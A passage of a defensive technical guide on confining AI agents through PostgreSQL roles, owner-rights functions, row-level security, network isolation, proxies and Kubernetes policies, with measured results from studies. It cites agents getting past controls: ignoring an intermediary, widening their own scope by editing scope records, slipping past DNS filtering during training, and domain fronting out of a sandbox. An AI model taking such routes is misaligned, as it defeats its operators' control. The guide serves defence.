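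At the shop, both side paths for a refund depend on a credential in the configuration file, so Kodathala's ranking is reasonable there. A broker for web requests can hold the payment key instead of the agent, but it can't do the same for the database login, because database clients use a different kind of connection. The shop must remove that login or replace it with one that cannot write refunds.

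## Making the database enforce the rule

An agent with a database login in its shell can do much less harm if the database itself refuses what the policy forbids. The shop can give its agent a login limited to reading orders and issuing refunds of up to $100. The agent can still log in to the database directly, but the database will reject a $950 refund.

The examples use PostgreSQL, where a role is an identity that can own tables and receive permissions. Some roles can log in, while others only hold permissions that their member roles inherit.

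### Separate roles

Small applications often use one login for everything, including migrations. That login owns the tables, so anyone who has it can drop them. The shop can divide the work as follows.

| Role | Who uses it | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| shop_owner | Nobody logs in as this role | Owns the tables and can alter or drop them |
| migrator | The release process, during a migration | Acts as shop_owner |
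| application | The order service and the refund API | Reads and changes rows |
| payout | The payout job | Reads approved refunds and marks them as paid |
| refund_writer | Nobody logs in as this role | Owns one function and has the few permissions it needs |
| agent | The login for each support task inherits from this role | Reads parts of the orders table and calls that function |

The application role can still write any refund, so its login has to stay out of the agent's shell. The migrator's login belongs only in the release process, not in a configuration file that a coding agent will read.

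### Grants and restricted views

When a PostgreSQL table is created, only its owner and superusers (administrators who skip permission checks) can access it. The owner gives other roles access through grants, each of which allows a role one kind of operation, such as reading, inserting, updating or deleting rows.

A grant can also cover only certain columns. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* gives the example of a user accounts table where ordinary users may read every column except the password hash. When a user named Alice requests every column, the database returns a permission error, but her query succeeds if she lists only the columns she may read. She can change her real name but not her user name. An agent with column grants will get the same error whenever it requests every column, so its instructions should list the ones it can use.

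Column grants hide the same columns in every row. To hide some rows, or show only part of a value, the shop can create a view, a stored query that other roles can read like a table. One view might list orders from the past 90 days, with only the last four digits of each phone number. The shop then gives the agent permission to read the view but not the table behind it.

By default, a PostgreSQL view reads its tables with the permissions of the view's owner. This lets the agent use the view without access to the tables, but the database then checks any row-level rules against the owner instead of the agent. If the view is meant to hide rows, its creator should mark it as a security barrier. Otherwise the database may evaluate a condition from the agent's query before the view's filter, and a function in that condition could reveal hidden rows.

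### A function as the only way to write

Grants can't enforce a $100 limit, because a role that may insert refunds may insert them for any amount. The usual solution is to withhold the insert permission and provide a function that checks each request before writing the refund. A PostgreSQL function normally runs with the caller's permissions, but one marked `SECURITY DEFINER` runs with its owner's, so the agent can call it without being able to write to the table directly.

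The function also has to know which customer the agent is serving. The shop can have its credential broker create a login for each task and record the login and the customer in a table, here called `support_tasks`. An administrator then runs this setup once:

```sql
BEGIN;

CREATE ROLE refund_writer NOLOGIN;
CREATE ROLE agent NOLOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop TO refund_writer, agent;

GRANT SELECT ON shop.orders, shop.support_tasks TO refund_writer;
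GRANT INSERT ON shop.refunds TO refund_writer;
GRANT SELECT (id, customer_id, status, total) ON shop.orders TO agent;

ALTER TABLE shop.refunds ADD UNIQUE (order_id);

CREATE FUNCTION shop.issue_refund(p_order bigint, p_amount numeric)
RETURNS void
LANGUAGE plpgsql
SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
AS $$
BEGIN
  IF (p_amount > 0 AND p_amount <= 100) IS NOT TRUE THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'amount is outside the agent limit';
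  END IF;

  IF NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1
    FROM shop.orders o
    JOIN shop.support_tasks t ON t.customer_id = o.customer_id
    WHERE o.id = p_order AND t.login = session_user
  ) THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'order does not belong to the customer of this task';
  END IF;

  INSERT INTO shop.refunds (order_id, amount, status, requested_by)
  VALUES (p_order, p_amount, 'approved', session_user);
END;
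$$;

ALTER FUNCTION shop.issue_refund(bigint, numeric) OWNER TO refund_writer;
REVOKE ALL ON FUNCTION shop.issue_refund(bigint, numeric) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION shop.issue_refund(bigint, numeric) TO agent;

COMMIT;
```

With a task login that inherits from the agent role, the agent gets these results:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Insert a row into the refunds table directly | Permission error |
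| Call the function for $950 | Error from the amount check |
| Call it for $80 on another customer's order | Error from the ownership check |
| Call it for $80 on an order that already has a refund | Error from the uniqueness rule |
| Call it for $80 on an unrefunded order of the right customer | The function adds the refund, and the next payout returns the money |

The function identifies the task by `session_user`, the login that opened the connection. `current_user` would not work, because inside a function that runs with its owner's rights, it returns the owner. If every agent shared one login, the function could still enforce the $100 limit but could not determine whose orders the agent may refund.

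The uniqueness rule is set on the table, so it also applies to the refund API and holds even if two requests arrive at the same moment. A check inside the function could miss a duplicate then, because each request might look for an earlier refund before the other had written one. A daily limit on total refunds would have the same weakness unless the function locked a row shared by all requests that count toward the limit.

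The shop now has its $100 limit in two places, and somebody may change one and forget the other. The shop can avoid this by having the refund API call the same function for small refunds. Some teams dislike keeping business rules in a database because the rules then change through migrations and application developers may not know they exist. Those are real drawbacks, but a rule in the API's code doesn't apply to anyone who logs in to the database directly.

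Owner-rights functions need careful handling, because a mistake in one gives callers its owner's power. For this reason, the example's function belongs to a role that can do little else. CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* recommends three precautions:

- Fix the function's search path, the list of schemas (named groups of tables and functions) in which PostgreSQL looks up names, and put the schema for temporary objects last. Otherwise a caller might get the function to use an object of the caller's own making.
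- Have no schema in which untrusted users may create objects.
- Withdraw the permission to execute the function from the public, which PostgreSQL grants by default, and give it only to the roles that need it.

PostgreSQL's *Function Security* describes tight control over who can define objects as the strongest protection, because functions, triggers and row-level policies can all cause one user to run another's code unintentionally. The agent's role should therefore have no right to create any of them in a schema that other roles use. The function should also never build a query from text the caller supplies.

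These controls work only if the database software enforces them correctly. Help Net Security's *PostgreSQL security update fixes 52 vulnerabilities, ends support for PostgreSQL 14* (2026) describes an update released on 12 November. One of the flaws it fixed let users run cast functions, which convert values from one type to another, without the required permission. That flaw had the lowest severity score of the batch, 3.1, while 32 others scored 8.8. An agent with a direct login can send its own queries to the server, which exposes more of the database's code than a narrow API does. Installing updates promptly therefore matters more in such a deployment, and PostgreSQL 14 will receive no further updates.

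### Row-level security in PostgreSQL

The column grant in the example hides customers' addresses, but the agent can still list every order in the shop. Row-level security can restrict it to the orders of the customer it is helping. The table's owner turns the feature on and writes policies, each of which contains a condition that the database evaluates for every row:

```sql
ALTER TABLE shop.orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

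CREATE POLICY services ON shop.orders
  TO application, refund_writer
  USING (true);

GRANT SELECT ON shop.support_tasks TO agent;

CREATE POLICY task_customer ON shop.orders
  FOR SELECT TO agent
  USING (customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id
                         FROM shop.support_tasks
                         WHERE login = session_user));
```

The `USING` condition determines which existing rows a role can see or change. A policy can also include a `WITH CHECK` condition, which determines which rows a command may write. If a policy that covers updates has no `WITH CHECK`, the database also applies the `USING` condition to the new rows. In the documentation's account table example, users may update only their own row, and a `WITH CHECK` condition requires their command-line shell to be one from a short list.

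Once row-level security is on, a role without an applicable policy can't read or change any rows. Without the `services` policy, the example's order service would therefore find no orders, and neither would the refund function, which runs as `refund_writer`. The agent also needs permission to read `support_tasks`, because a policy's condition runs with the permissions of whoever sends the query. In the example, this permission also lets the agent see which customers other tasks serve. A policy on `support_tasks` could hide those tasks.

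If several policies apply, the database by default allows a row that satisfies any one of them. If somebody later adds a policy for a reporting tool without naming a role, that policy could therefore open every order to the agent. Restrictive policies add conditions that a row must meet in addition to the other policies. The documentation gives an example that lets an administrator see account records only over a local connection.

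PostgreSQL returns an error when a write violates `WITH CHECK`, but it silently omits rows that fail `USING`. An agent that looks up another customer's order will therefore find nothing, and it may wrongly tell the user that the order doesn't exist. PostgreSQL has a setting that returns an error whenever a policy would filter a query's results. The documentation recommends it for backups, where silently missing rows could be disastrous.

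Several things are exempt from the rules:

- Superusers and roles with the attribute `BYPASSRLS` always skip them. In the Supabase demonstration, the developer's agent connected through a role with such an exemption.
- A table's owner normally skips them too. The owner can choose to come under the rules with `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`, but can also turn them off again.
- Commands that affect a whole table, such as `TRUNCATE`, which empties it, are not subject to them.
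- Checks for uniqueness and for references between tables ignore them, so an error from such a check can reveal that a hidden row exists.

The exemptions for owners, superusers and `BYPASSRLS` roles have the same wording in the version 18 documentation hosted by begriffs open source. The owner's exemption matters most for the shop, because if the agent used the login that runs migrations, the database would ignore every policy in the example.

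### Identity the caller can change

Many applications use a single service account instead of creating a login for each task or customer. Compile N Run's *postgresql row level security* shows the usual pattern, in which the application stores the current user's ID in a session variable (a named value attached to its database connection) and the policy checks each row against that value.

This works well when the application writes every query. If a programmer forgets to filter by customer, the policy still returns only the right rows. The policy doesn't protect against an agent that can send its own queries, because the login that reads the variable can also set it to another customer's number. The agents that widened their own access in the hotel trials exploited the same kind of fault, since they could edit the record of their scope.

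Baig and colleagues point out that Microsoft's SQL Server can make the session's identity read-only for as long as the connection lasts, while MySQL's user variables can't be made read-only. The shop's policy identifies the customer by `session_user`, which PostgreSQL sets at login and an ordinary role can't change.

Sharing connections between requests adds another risk. If an application returns a connection to a pool with one customer's number still in the variable, the next request to use it will read that customer's rows. The query itself is correct, and nothing unusual appears in the log. Baig and colleagues avoided this by opening a new connection for every request. They at first described the added delay as negligible, but later measured it at 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query. Their connection ran through a private network tunnel, so the delay would be shorter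 in most deployments. They now recommend reconsidering the use of a pool, with the variable reset each time a request takes a connection, although a faulty reset would cause the same leak they wanted to prevent.

### A read-only role or a read-only tool

Some database tools for agents are meant to run only queries that read data. A tool that enforces this by inspecting the text of each query has to recognize every way a query can change data. For example, a query that begins with `SELECT` can call a function that inserts a row, such as the shop's refund function. Other tools open the session in read-only mode, but PostgreSQL lets a client change that setting, so a tool that passes on arbitrary text might also pass on the command that turns the mode off.

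A role without write permissions is a stronger safeguard, because the database checks each operation as it runs, regardless of how the query was worded or which program sent it. The restriction still holds if the agent finds the tool's password and connects from its shell. Permissions to execute functions also need checking, because a function that runs with its owner's permissions and that any role can execute could let a supposedly read-only role write.

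A read-only copy of the database adds further protection. Baig and colleagues measured performance through a read-only account on a replica, a copy that follows the main database and accepts no writes from clients. An agent that only analyses data could use the same arrangement, and even a stray login with full permissions couldn't change anything on the replica.

### What a bypass yields at two enforcement points

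In Baig and colleagues' hotel system, every query needed a filter so that it returned only the right hotels' rows. With dozens of tools and many tables, programmers could forget the filter in many places, and each omission would leak data without raising an error. The team designed two ways to apply the filter in a single place.

In the first design, the database enforces the filter. The tool server's account can read views but none of the tables behind them. Each view runs with its owner's permissions and returns only rows within the session's scope, which is the list of hotels the current user may see. A query that names a table directly fails with MySQL error 1142 because the account lacks permission to read it.

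The second design leaves the database unchanged and puts the filter in one module of the application. The module rejects plain query text and accepts only query objects. The program that builds these objects always adds the filter. A programmer who tries to run an unfiltered query gets an error at that line. But the database account can still read every row of every table, so any code that uses it to connect without the module can read every hotel's data.

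| | Filter in the database | Filter in an application module |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the database | A view for each table, helper functions and restricted accounts | None |
| A programmer forgets the filter | The view applies it anyway | The module raises an error |
| A program connects without the module | Error 1142 on any table | Every hotel's rows |

The system that Baig and colleagues measured ran the weaker design because changing the production database required an approval they didn't yet have. They saw error 1142 only on a local copy with the production schema. Their software won't start until an operator chooses one of the designs by name, so nobody ends up with the weaker one by accident.

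On MySQL, even the stronger design has a gap if an agent obtains the account's login. The agent can't read the tables directly, but the views take the scope from a user variable, which the agent could change to read other hotels' rows. Denying table access with error 1142 therefore reliably blocks direct table queries that omit the scope, but is less effective against an agent that deliberately seeks another hotel's data. PostgreSQL can close this gap with policies based on the login, as at the shop.

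Joins, which combine rows from several tables, are easy to overlook in either design. A filter on reservations doesn't limit the customer records that a query joins to them, so each table an agent can reach needs its own filter. In the hotel database, about two fifths of the links between tables connected one hotel's records to another's at least once. The worst link did so in 15.72 percent of rows, because hotels shared a register of returning guests. Every cross-hotel record the researchers inspected contained a name and a telephone number.

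### The cost in query speed

A filter on every query can slow a database badly if the database can't use its indexes. An index on the hotel column works like the index in a book, letting the database go straight to the rows for hotel 12 instead of reading them all.

When a user is allowed to see several hotels, the view has to compare each row's hotel with a list in the session. The obvious way is to pass both to a function that checks whether the list contains the hotel, but with the column inside a function call, MySQL has to read the whole index instead of looking up the matching hotels. Baig and colleagues tested several ways to write the filter on their largest indexed table, with a list of three hotels.

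| Way to write the filter | Median time |
|---|---|
| Function that searches a JSON list | 5,781 ms |
| Function that searches a comma-separated list | 1,330 ms |
| List converted into a small table and joined | 101 ms |
| List written into each query by the application | 81 ms |

The first method takes 57 times as long as the third. Both enforce the same rule and return the same rows, so the slowdown comes from how the first method's filter is written rather than from enforcement itself. The third method uses MySQL's `JSON_TABLE` to turn the list into rows. This leaves the hotel column by itself on one side of a comparison, so the database can look up each hotel in the index. The fourth method is the fastest, but it depends on the application to supply the right list every time.

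The remedy only helps where an index exists. About a fifth of the tables that the tools could use had no index on the hotel column, so the database read the whole table whichever filter it used. One older table stored hotel numbers as text, and comparing them with integers also prevented an index lookup.

The application module also slowed down for users with many hotels. Its queries took about 1.1 seconds for a user with 10 hotels and 10 seconds for a user with 15, because MySQL switched to a different index somewhere in between. The query form used by the views took 1.5 seconds with 20 hotels. Baig and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the lack of an index covering both the hotel and the mark for deleted rows, but they couldn't add one to the read-only replica to confirm this. In their system, the stronger design was also faster for users with many hotels, but these figures come from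 one schema over three days, and the exact thresholds won't carry over to other databases.

### External policy engines

Native permissions are also poorly suited to rules that depend on circumstances. *ARCADE* (Yelisetty, Sural and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a cardiologist who may read her own specialty's records during her shift and from the hospital's network. With roles alone, a hospital would need a separate role for each combination of department, shift and location. Administrators tend to use one broad role instead, which allows far more access than anyone needs.

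ARCADE connects MySQL and PostgreSQL to Cedar, a policy language with its own decision engine. Cedar runs as a separate server and judges each request by the user, the operation, the database object, and the context, such as the time and the client's network address. The database consults it in a fixed order:

1. The database checks its native permissions. If they allow the request, it runs immediately, and Cedar never receives it.
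2. If they don't, a plugin sends the request to Cedar.
3. If a Cedar policy permits the request, the database runs it.
4. If Cedar refuses, fails to answer or returns something malformed, the native refusal stands.

With this order, a failure of the Cedar server can't lock out users who have native permissions or let anyone else in. Yelisetty and colleagues cut network connections, killed the server, corrupted its replies and overloaded it, and found that none of these failures granted access.

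Because the database consults Cedar only when its own grants don't already allow a request, Cedar can add access but never withdraw it. If the shop's agent already has a grant to insert refunds, a Cedar policy against such inserts has no effect. An administrator has to revoke the broad grants first and then write policies that restore what people need. Yelisetty and colleagues considered and rejected consulting Cedar on every request, partly because it would slow every query and partly because a compromised policy server could then block legitimate users. For an agent, many defenders would accept that risk to be able to forbid actions that existing grants allow.

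The measured slowdown was small in realistic workloads. On TPC-C, a standard benchmark that imitates order processing, throughput fell by 3.9 percent on MySQL and 1.3 percent on PostgreSQL, both within the normal variation between runs. A heavier test with 16 simultaneous threads on MySQL cut throughput by 15.6 percent, from 26,629 to 22,467 queries per second. In these tests, the databases and the Cedar server shared one machine, and the plugins reuse recent decisions. With an artificial network delay of 50 milliseconds, a query that needed a decision from Cedar took 56 milliseconds. One Cedar server comfortably handled 1,000 requests per second, but at 1,200 the median wait rose above a second.

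ARCADE would be of limited use to the shop. Its prototype decides whether a user may use a table, column or function, and the request it sends doesn't include the refund amount. It could allow the agent to call `issue_refund` only during business hours, for example, but the $100 limit would have to stay inside the function. The prototype also adds roughly 800 lines to the databases' own code, so a team that rents a managed database probably can't install it.

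### Rules that permissions express badly

Permissions work best for rules that depend on data in the same database. For example, the order service won't change an address after the parcel has left. If only the warehouse's system records the departure, the database can't enforce that rule. Permissions also can't distinguish queries by their purpose.

Approvals are the hardest case at the shop because a supervisor may withdraw one before the refund goes through. If approvals are rows in the shop's own database, a second function can handle the $950 refund. It locks the approval row, checks that the approval is still valid and covers this order and amount, and writes the refund, all in one transaction, which the database completes in full or not at all. If a supervisor tries to withdraw the approval at the same moment, either the withdrawal is saved first and the function refuses the refund,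 or the withdrawal has to wait until the refund has been written.

The policy must lock the clearance row while reading it, or a user may see data they are no longer cleared for. PostgreSQL's documentation describes an administrator who lowers a user's clearance and, in the same transaction, changes a record that the user should no longer see. If the user's query is already waiting for that record, it can return the new text because the policy still reads the old clearance. Locking the row is the simplest fix the documentation gives, but it requires either giving users the right to update the clearance table or putting the lookup in a function that runs with its owner's rights.

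A database lock can't prevent changes in another system. Suppose supervisors approve refunds in a ticketing system, and a program copies the approvals to the database every five minutes. A supervisor withdraws an approval at 14:11, the agent requests the refund at 14:13, and the database accepts it because the next copy arrives at 14:15. If the function queried the ticketing system directly, the gap would shrink to a fraction of a second, but a supervisor could still withdraw the approval between the response and the write. Large refunds would also stop whenever the ticketing system was down. Commit-time authorization requires the check and the write to be one indivisible step, which rules out both the periodic copy and the direct query.

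The most reliable solution is to keep the official record of approvals in the shop's database, in a table that only the supervisors' role can change. The ticketing system can still display them. If the shop can't move its approvals, it can still catch withdrawn ones before the hourly payout. Withdrawing an approval can mark the refund as cancelled, and the payout job can check the ticketing system again just before it pays. This catches nearly all late withdrawals, but not one that arrives during the payment itself.

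## Removing network routes and sending traffic through an intermediary

The database's restrictions on the agent's role don't help if the agent finds a forgotten copy of the application's login. The shop can guard against this by changing the network so that nothing the agent sends reaches the database.

Exclusion removes a route entirely, so the agent cannot connect even with a valid login. Routing keeps one route, which leads to an intermediary, such as a gateway or proxy, outside the agent's control. The intermediary checks each request and forwards those it allows. In the condition for a possible effect, exclusion makes route(*f*) false, while routing leaves it true for the intermediary, whose rules then determine what the agent can do.

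The shop needs to remove its agent's direct network routes, because the agent could otherwise ignore the intermediary, as Kodathala's test agents did. It also needs the intermediary, because without one the agent couldn't issue even an $80 refund.

### The refund example before and after

In the new arrangement, the intermediary offers the agent three operations: looking up an order, looking up a charge and requesting a refund. It passes each request to the refund service, which here includes the refund API and the payout job. The agent's program also has to call the language model, so the intermediary forwards those calls to the model's provider.

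| Connection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to intermediary | No intermediary exists | Allowed |
| Agent to refund service | Allowed | No route |
| Agent to database | Allowed | No route |
| Agent to payment provider | Allowed | No route |
| Agent to any other address | Allowed | No route |
| Intermediary to refund service and model provider | No intermediary exists | Allowed |
| Refund service to database and payment provider | Allowed | Allowed |
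| Any other program to database | Allowed with a valid login | Refused, except for the order service |
| Any other program to payment provider | Allowed with a valid key | Refused, if the provider can tie a key to certain network addresses |

The agent can now issue a $950 refund only through the refund API, which holds it until a supervisor approves it. The agent can no longer write a row for the payout job.

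The rules in the table restrict the database connection at both ends. The database will still refuse an agent that somebody later starts on a machine without outgoing restrictions, and the original agent will still have no route to the database if somebody loosens the database's rules.

The payment provider is a separate company, so the shop controls only part of that restriction. Tying the key to the refund service's network address works only if the agent's traffic leaves from a different address. Many companies send all their outgoing traffic through one shared address, so the provider can't tell the agent's requests from the refund service's.

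### Closing the agent's environment

Linux can put a group of programs in a network namespace, which has its own network interfaces, addresses and routes. If the namespace has no interface to the outside, the programs in it can't connect to the database, the payment provider or the cloud metadata service.

Anthropic's deployment guide for Claude Code describes a container in which name lookups and direct connections to other hosts fail. The operator then gives the container one way out, a Unix socket that connects to a proxy on the host. A Unix socket is a special file that programs on the same machine use to exchange data. A virtual machine can use a similar virtual socket instead of a network interface.

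Anthropic built Claude Code's own sandbox on the same idea. The operating system applies the limit, so it also covers scripts and any programs they start, which a filter on the text of commands can miss. But according to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, if the sandbox can't start, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. A company that relies on the sandbox should turn on the setting that makes this an error.

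On rented cloud machines, an operator can place the agent in a private network with no internet connection and add firewall rules that block all outgoing traffic except to the proxy. This policy, called default-deny egress, blocks everything that no rule allows. A list of forbidden destinations fails whenever someone starts a new internal service and nobody adds it to the list.

The database also needs its own limits on which sources can connect to it. In PostgreSQL, for instance, an administrator can use a configuration file to specify which roles may connect from which addresses. However, an address identifies only a machine, so a connection from a shell on the same machine as the refund service would pass the address check.

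The database can also check each client's workload identity. The refund service presents a certificate that identifies it, and the database rejects clients without one. This works only if the agent's shell can't read the certificate's private key.

### Kubernetes network policies

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers on a group of machines, called a cluster. It runs them in units called pods, and its network policies state which pods may connect to which. The shop could write one policy for each end of the connection:

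```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-egress
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: intermediary
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8443
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
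kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: database-ingress
  namespace: shop
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: database
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: refund-service
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: order-service
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 5432
```

The first policy lets every pod in the `agents` namespace (a named section of the cluster, unrelated to Linux network namespaces) connect only to the intermediary. The second lets the database accept connections only from the refund and order services. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a connection between two pods works only if the rules at both ends allow it.

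The first policy also blocks name lookups, so the agent's program needs the intermediary's IP address in its configuration. The second relies on labels, so an agent with permission to create pods in the `shop` namespace could start one labelled `refund-service` and connect to the database from there.

Kubernetes relies on a network plugin to enforce these policies. Without a suitable plugin, it accepts a policy but the policy has no effect. minikube's *Network Policy* notes that a default installation of minikube, which developers use to run a small cluster on their own computer, doesn't support network policies. A team could therefore write both policies, see no error, and still have an open network.

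Even with a suitable plugin, Kubernetes documents several limits as of version 1.36:

- Policies only add permissions. If a colleague adds one that allows all outgoing traffic, it overrides the restriction, and no further policy can take the permission back.
- A pod can always connect to itself and to the machine it runs on, so the agent can reach services that listen there.
- With most plugins, policies don't apply to a pod that uses its machine's network directly.
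- A pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may run unprotected for a while, and connections that are already open may survive a change.
- The guarantee covers three common protocols, TCP, UDP and SCTP. Plugins differ on others, such as the one behind the ping command.
- Policies can't log the connections they block.

A network policy can block connections that bypass the gateway, but it can't redirect them there, so the operator still has to configure the agent's program to use the gateway.

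### Rules by domain name

Standard network policies identify outside services by IP address, but many services change their addresses often, so some plugins accept domain names. One of them, Cilium, monitors the agent's DNS lookups, records the addresses returned, and allows connections to them. Cilium's developers point out that the lookup and the connection are separate requests handled by different parts of the software.

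The connection check therefore still checks an address. Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* states that domain rules share all the limitations of address rules. One important limitation is that large hosting networks serve thousands of websites from the same addresses. If the shop allows one of these sites by name, the agent may also be able to connect to others at the same address.

A forward proxy avoids this by making the connection for the client. The client sends the proxy the hostname of the server, and the proxy checks it before connecting. Programs usually get the proxy's address from environment variables, but they don't have to use it. Most common download tools do, according to Anthropic, while the built-in web request function of Node.js, which runs JavaScript, ignores the variables by default.

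If the agent's environment has a direct route, a program that isn't configured to use the proxy bypasses it without anyone intending it. If the direct route has been removed, the program fails with an error, and someone can correct its settings. Firewall rules can also redirect its traffic to a transparent proxy, which doesn't require any proxy settings in the program.

### What a proxy can see

Most web traffic is encrypted between the client and the destination. Many proxies do not decrypt it and read only the destination name that the client sends. Others decrypt each request, inspect it, and encrypt it again before sending it on.

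| | Proxy that reads only the name | Proxy that decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The name the client states | Also the name inside the encrypted request |
| Operation | Hidden | Visible, so reading a charge and creating a refund look different |
| Amount and other details | Hidden | Visible |
| Account and credential | Hidden | Visible, and the proxy can insert a credential |
| Reply | Only its size and timing | Visible, so the proxy can remove sensitive parts |
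| Effort and risk | Little setup | The agent's environment must trust the proxy's certificates, and the proxy handles everything in plain text |

A name-only proxy can let traffic through to a site it doesn't allow. In domain fronting, a client gives an allowed name when it opens the connection and a different name inside the encrypted request. If one hosting network serves both sites, it may deliver the request to the site named inside. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox may be able to do this, because the sandbox's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default. The proxy in Docker's agent sandboxes doesn't inspect content either, but it blocks connections that don't use web protocols, which would include an ordinary database login.

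The shop's intermediary can read whole requests without intercepting an encrypted connection, because the agent sends its requests to the intermediary, which then opens its own connection to the refund service. But each task needs a purpose-built operation, whereas a decrypting proxy can handle any web service.

### What gets through an allowlist

**Name lookups** (DNS queries) can carry data in and out of a network even if a firewall blocks every other connection. When a program looks up an unfamiliar name, the local name server forwards the query to a server run by the domain's owner, who sees the name and chooses the answer. In September 2026, the Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent had bypassed DNS filtering during a training run and queried an outside chatbot.

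The safest fix is to block the agent from making DNS lookups. It can instead send domain names to a forward proxy, which looks them up. If the agent must make its own lookups, a filtering DNS server can refuse names that aren't on an approved list. Cilium's *Standalone DNS Proxy (alpha)* shows a test in which such a server, still an early version, answered for an allowed domain and refused another even while Cilium's main program was unavailable.

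**Shared domains** host the accounts of many unrelated people. Docker and Anthropic both give github.com as an example. A coding agent may need it to fetch the company's code, but allowing the domain also lets the agent upload files to a stranger's account there. The attack on Claude Cowork, in which the attacker supplied a key to their own Anthropic account, exploited the same weakness. To allow only the company's account, the proxy has to decrypt the request or receive it directly.

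Allowlists also tend to grow. When a command in Claude Code's sandbox tries to reach a new domain, the user can refuse, allow it once or allow it permanently. A developer who wants to finish a task may well allow it permanently, which leaves that route open in every later session.

**Package downloads** are a common reason for exceptions. Coding agents often need software libraries from public registries, where anyone can publish and installing a package can run its code. A package that was safe when the team approved it may become unsafe in a later release. Kodathala cites postmark-mcp, which had 15 clean releases before a version that secretly sent out email.

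Teams can reduce this risk with an internal copy of the registry that contains only approved versions and accepts no uploads. This suits an agent that has to add libraries as it works, but someone must keep the copy up to date. Alternatively, teams can install the libraries before the agent starts and then close the route, which is simpler and works for most routine repairs.

### Narrow operations and general query tools

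An intermediary can also recreate the gap. If the shop's intermediary offered a tool that runs any database query under the application's login, the agent could still write a $950 refund, even though every request passed through the intermediary.

The shop's intermediary avoids this because each operation does one thing and takes only a few values. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar structure on a much larger scale at Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba Cloud's gateway turns each operation of an existing API into exactly one tool and decides which tools each user's agent may find and call. The services behind it accept requests only through connections that the gateway manages. By the time of the paper, the company had tested the conversion on roughly 10,000 operations from 315 products, and the gateway had been in production for eight months.

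Giving each operation its own tool is said to help models choose tools and fill in values more reliably. It also lets authorization rules allow or forbid each operation by name. But a narrow tool can still be dangerous. If an API operation deletes a storage volume, so does its tool, so someone still has to decide which operations an agent needs.

Some work requires open-ended queries, such as looking for patterns in thousands of failed orders. For these queries, the intermediary should connect with a read-only role that can access only suitable views, so that the database limits what data the agent can reach.

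### What an intermediary achieved in tests

Millstone and colleagues tested their proxy with simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work. The proxy could refuse a call, narrow a query, remove records or fields from the reply, and mask sensitive text.

The researchers gave 71 tasks to agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. They ran every task three times in each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials. The primary comparison covers 1,704 of the planned trials. All agents in it had six written rules about handling data, and half also worked through the proxy.

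A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change took place. Another language model judged whether the agent had done the task. A result counted as "safe and useful" only if the agent completed allowed work without a failure or any other disclosure of protected facts.

| | No rules, no proxy | Written rules | Written rules and proxy |
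|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the agent | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The written rules led agents to reveal less in their answers but had little effect on what they read or changed. The proxy nearly eliminated all three kinds of failure. With each scenario weighted equally, regardless of its number of tasks, the proxy reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

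The drop from 57.6 to 0.2 percent mostly reflects protected data that no longer reached the agent. Without the proxy, an agent can receive such data because a tool returns whole records, even if the agent never repeats the data. Harmful outcomes fell by less. Exact values in answers fell from 3.7 to 0.2 percent, and forbidden changes fell from 5.5 percent to none. Keeping data away from the agent is still valuable, because an injected instruction can't make an agent reveal something it never received.

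The proxy also remained effective against a persistent attacker. On 20 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an adversary that changed its requests after each reply. The adversary caused failures in 173 of 231 completed runs without the proxy and in 2 of 227 with it.

In another comparison, a second model reviewed a Claude Sonnet agent's messages, in place of a proxy that checked its tool calls. The failure rate was 58.6 percent, because the reviewer saw only text the agent wrote after the tools had returned data or made changes.

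The proxy reduced task fulfilment by about 18 percentage points, from 79.1 to 60.9 percent. This was partly because the policy refused or held the requested operation in 12 of the 71 tasks (17 percent), and no agent behind the proxy completed any of those. They could account for most of the drop if agents without the proxy completed nearly all of them. Agents behind the proxy fulfilled 71.7 percent of the tasks in which it altered requests or replies, and 90 percent of those it left alone. It left only five tasks alone, too few to estimate how often such a proxy would disrupt ordinary work.

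Some information leaked even though the proxy worked as designed. In 4 of 1,065 trials with the full proxy, the agent's answer contained a protected email address it had never received. The agent had worked out the address from the person's name and the company's usual email format.

In another trial, an agent filtered records by an email field that the proxy had masked. The replies hid the addresses but revealed how many records matched, so the agent learned parts of the hidden text by making its filters more specific. The automatic measure didn't count this as a failure, so the 0.2 percent doesn't include it. General query tools are especially exposed to this problem because they let the agent choose its own filters. The researchers suggest rounding the counts, requiring a minimum number of matches or limiting how many queries an agent may make, but they didn't test any of these.

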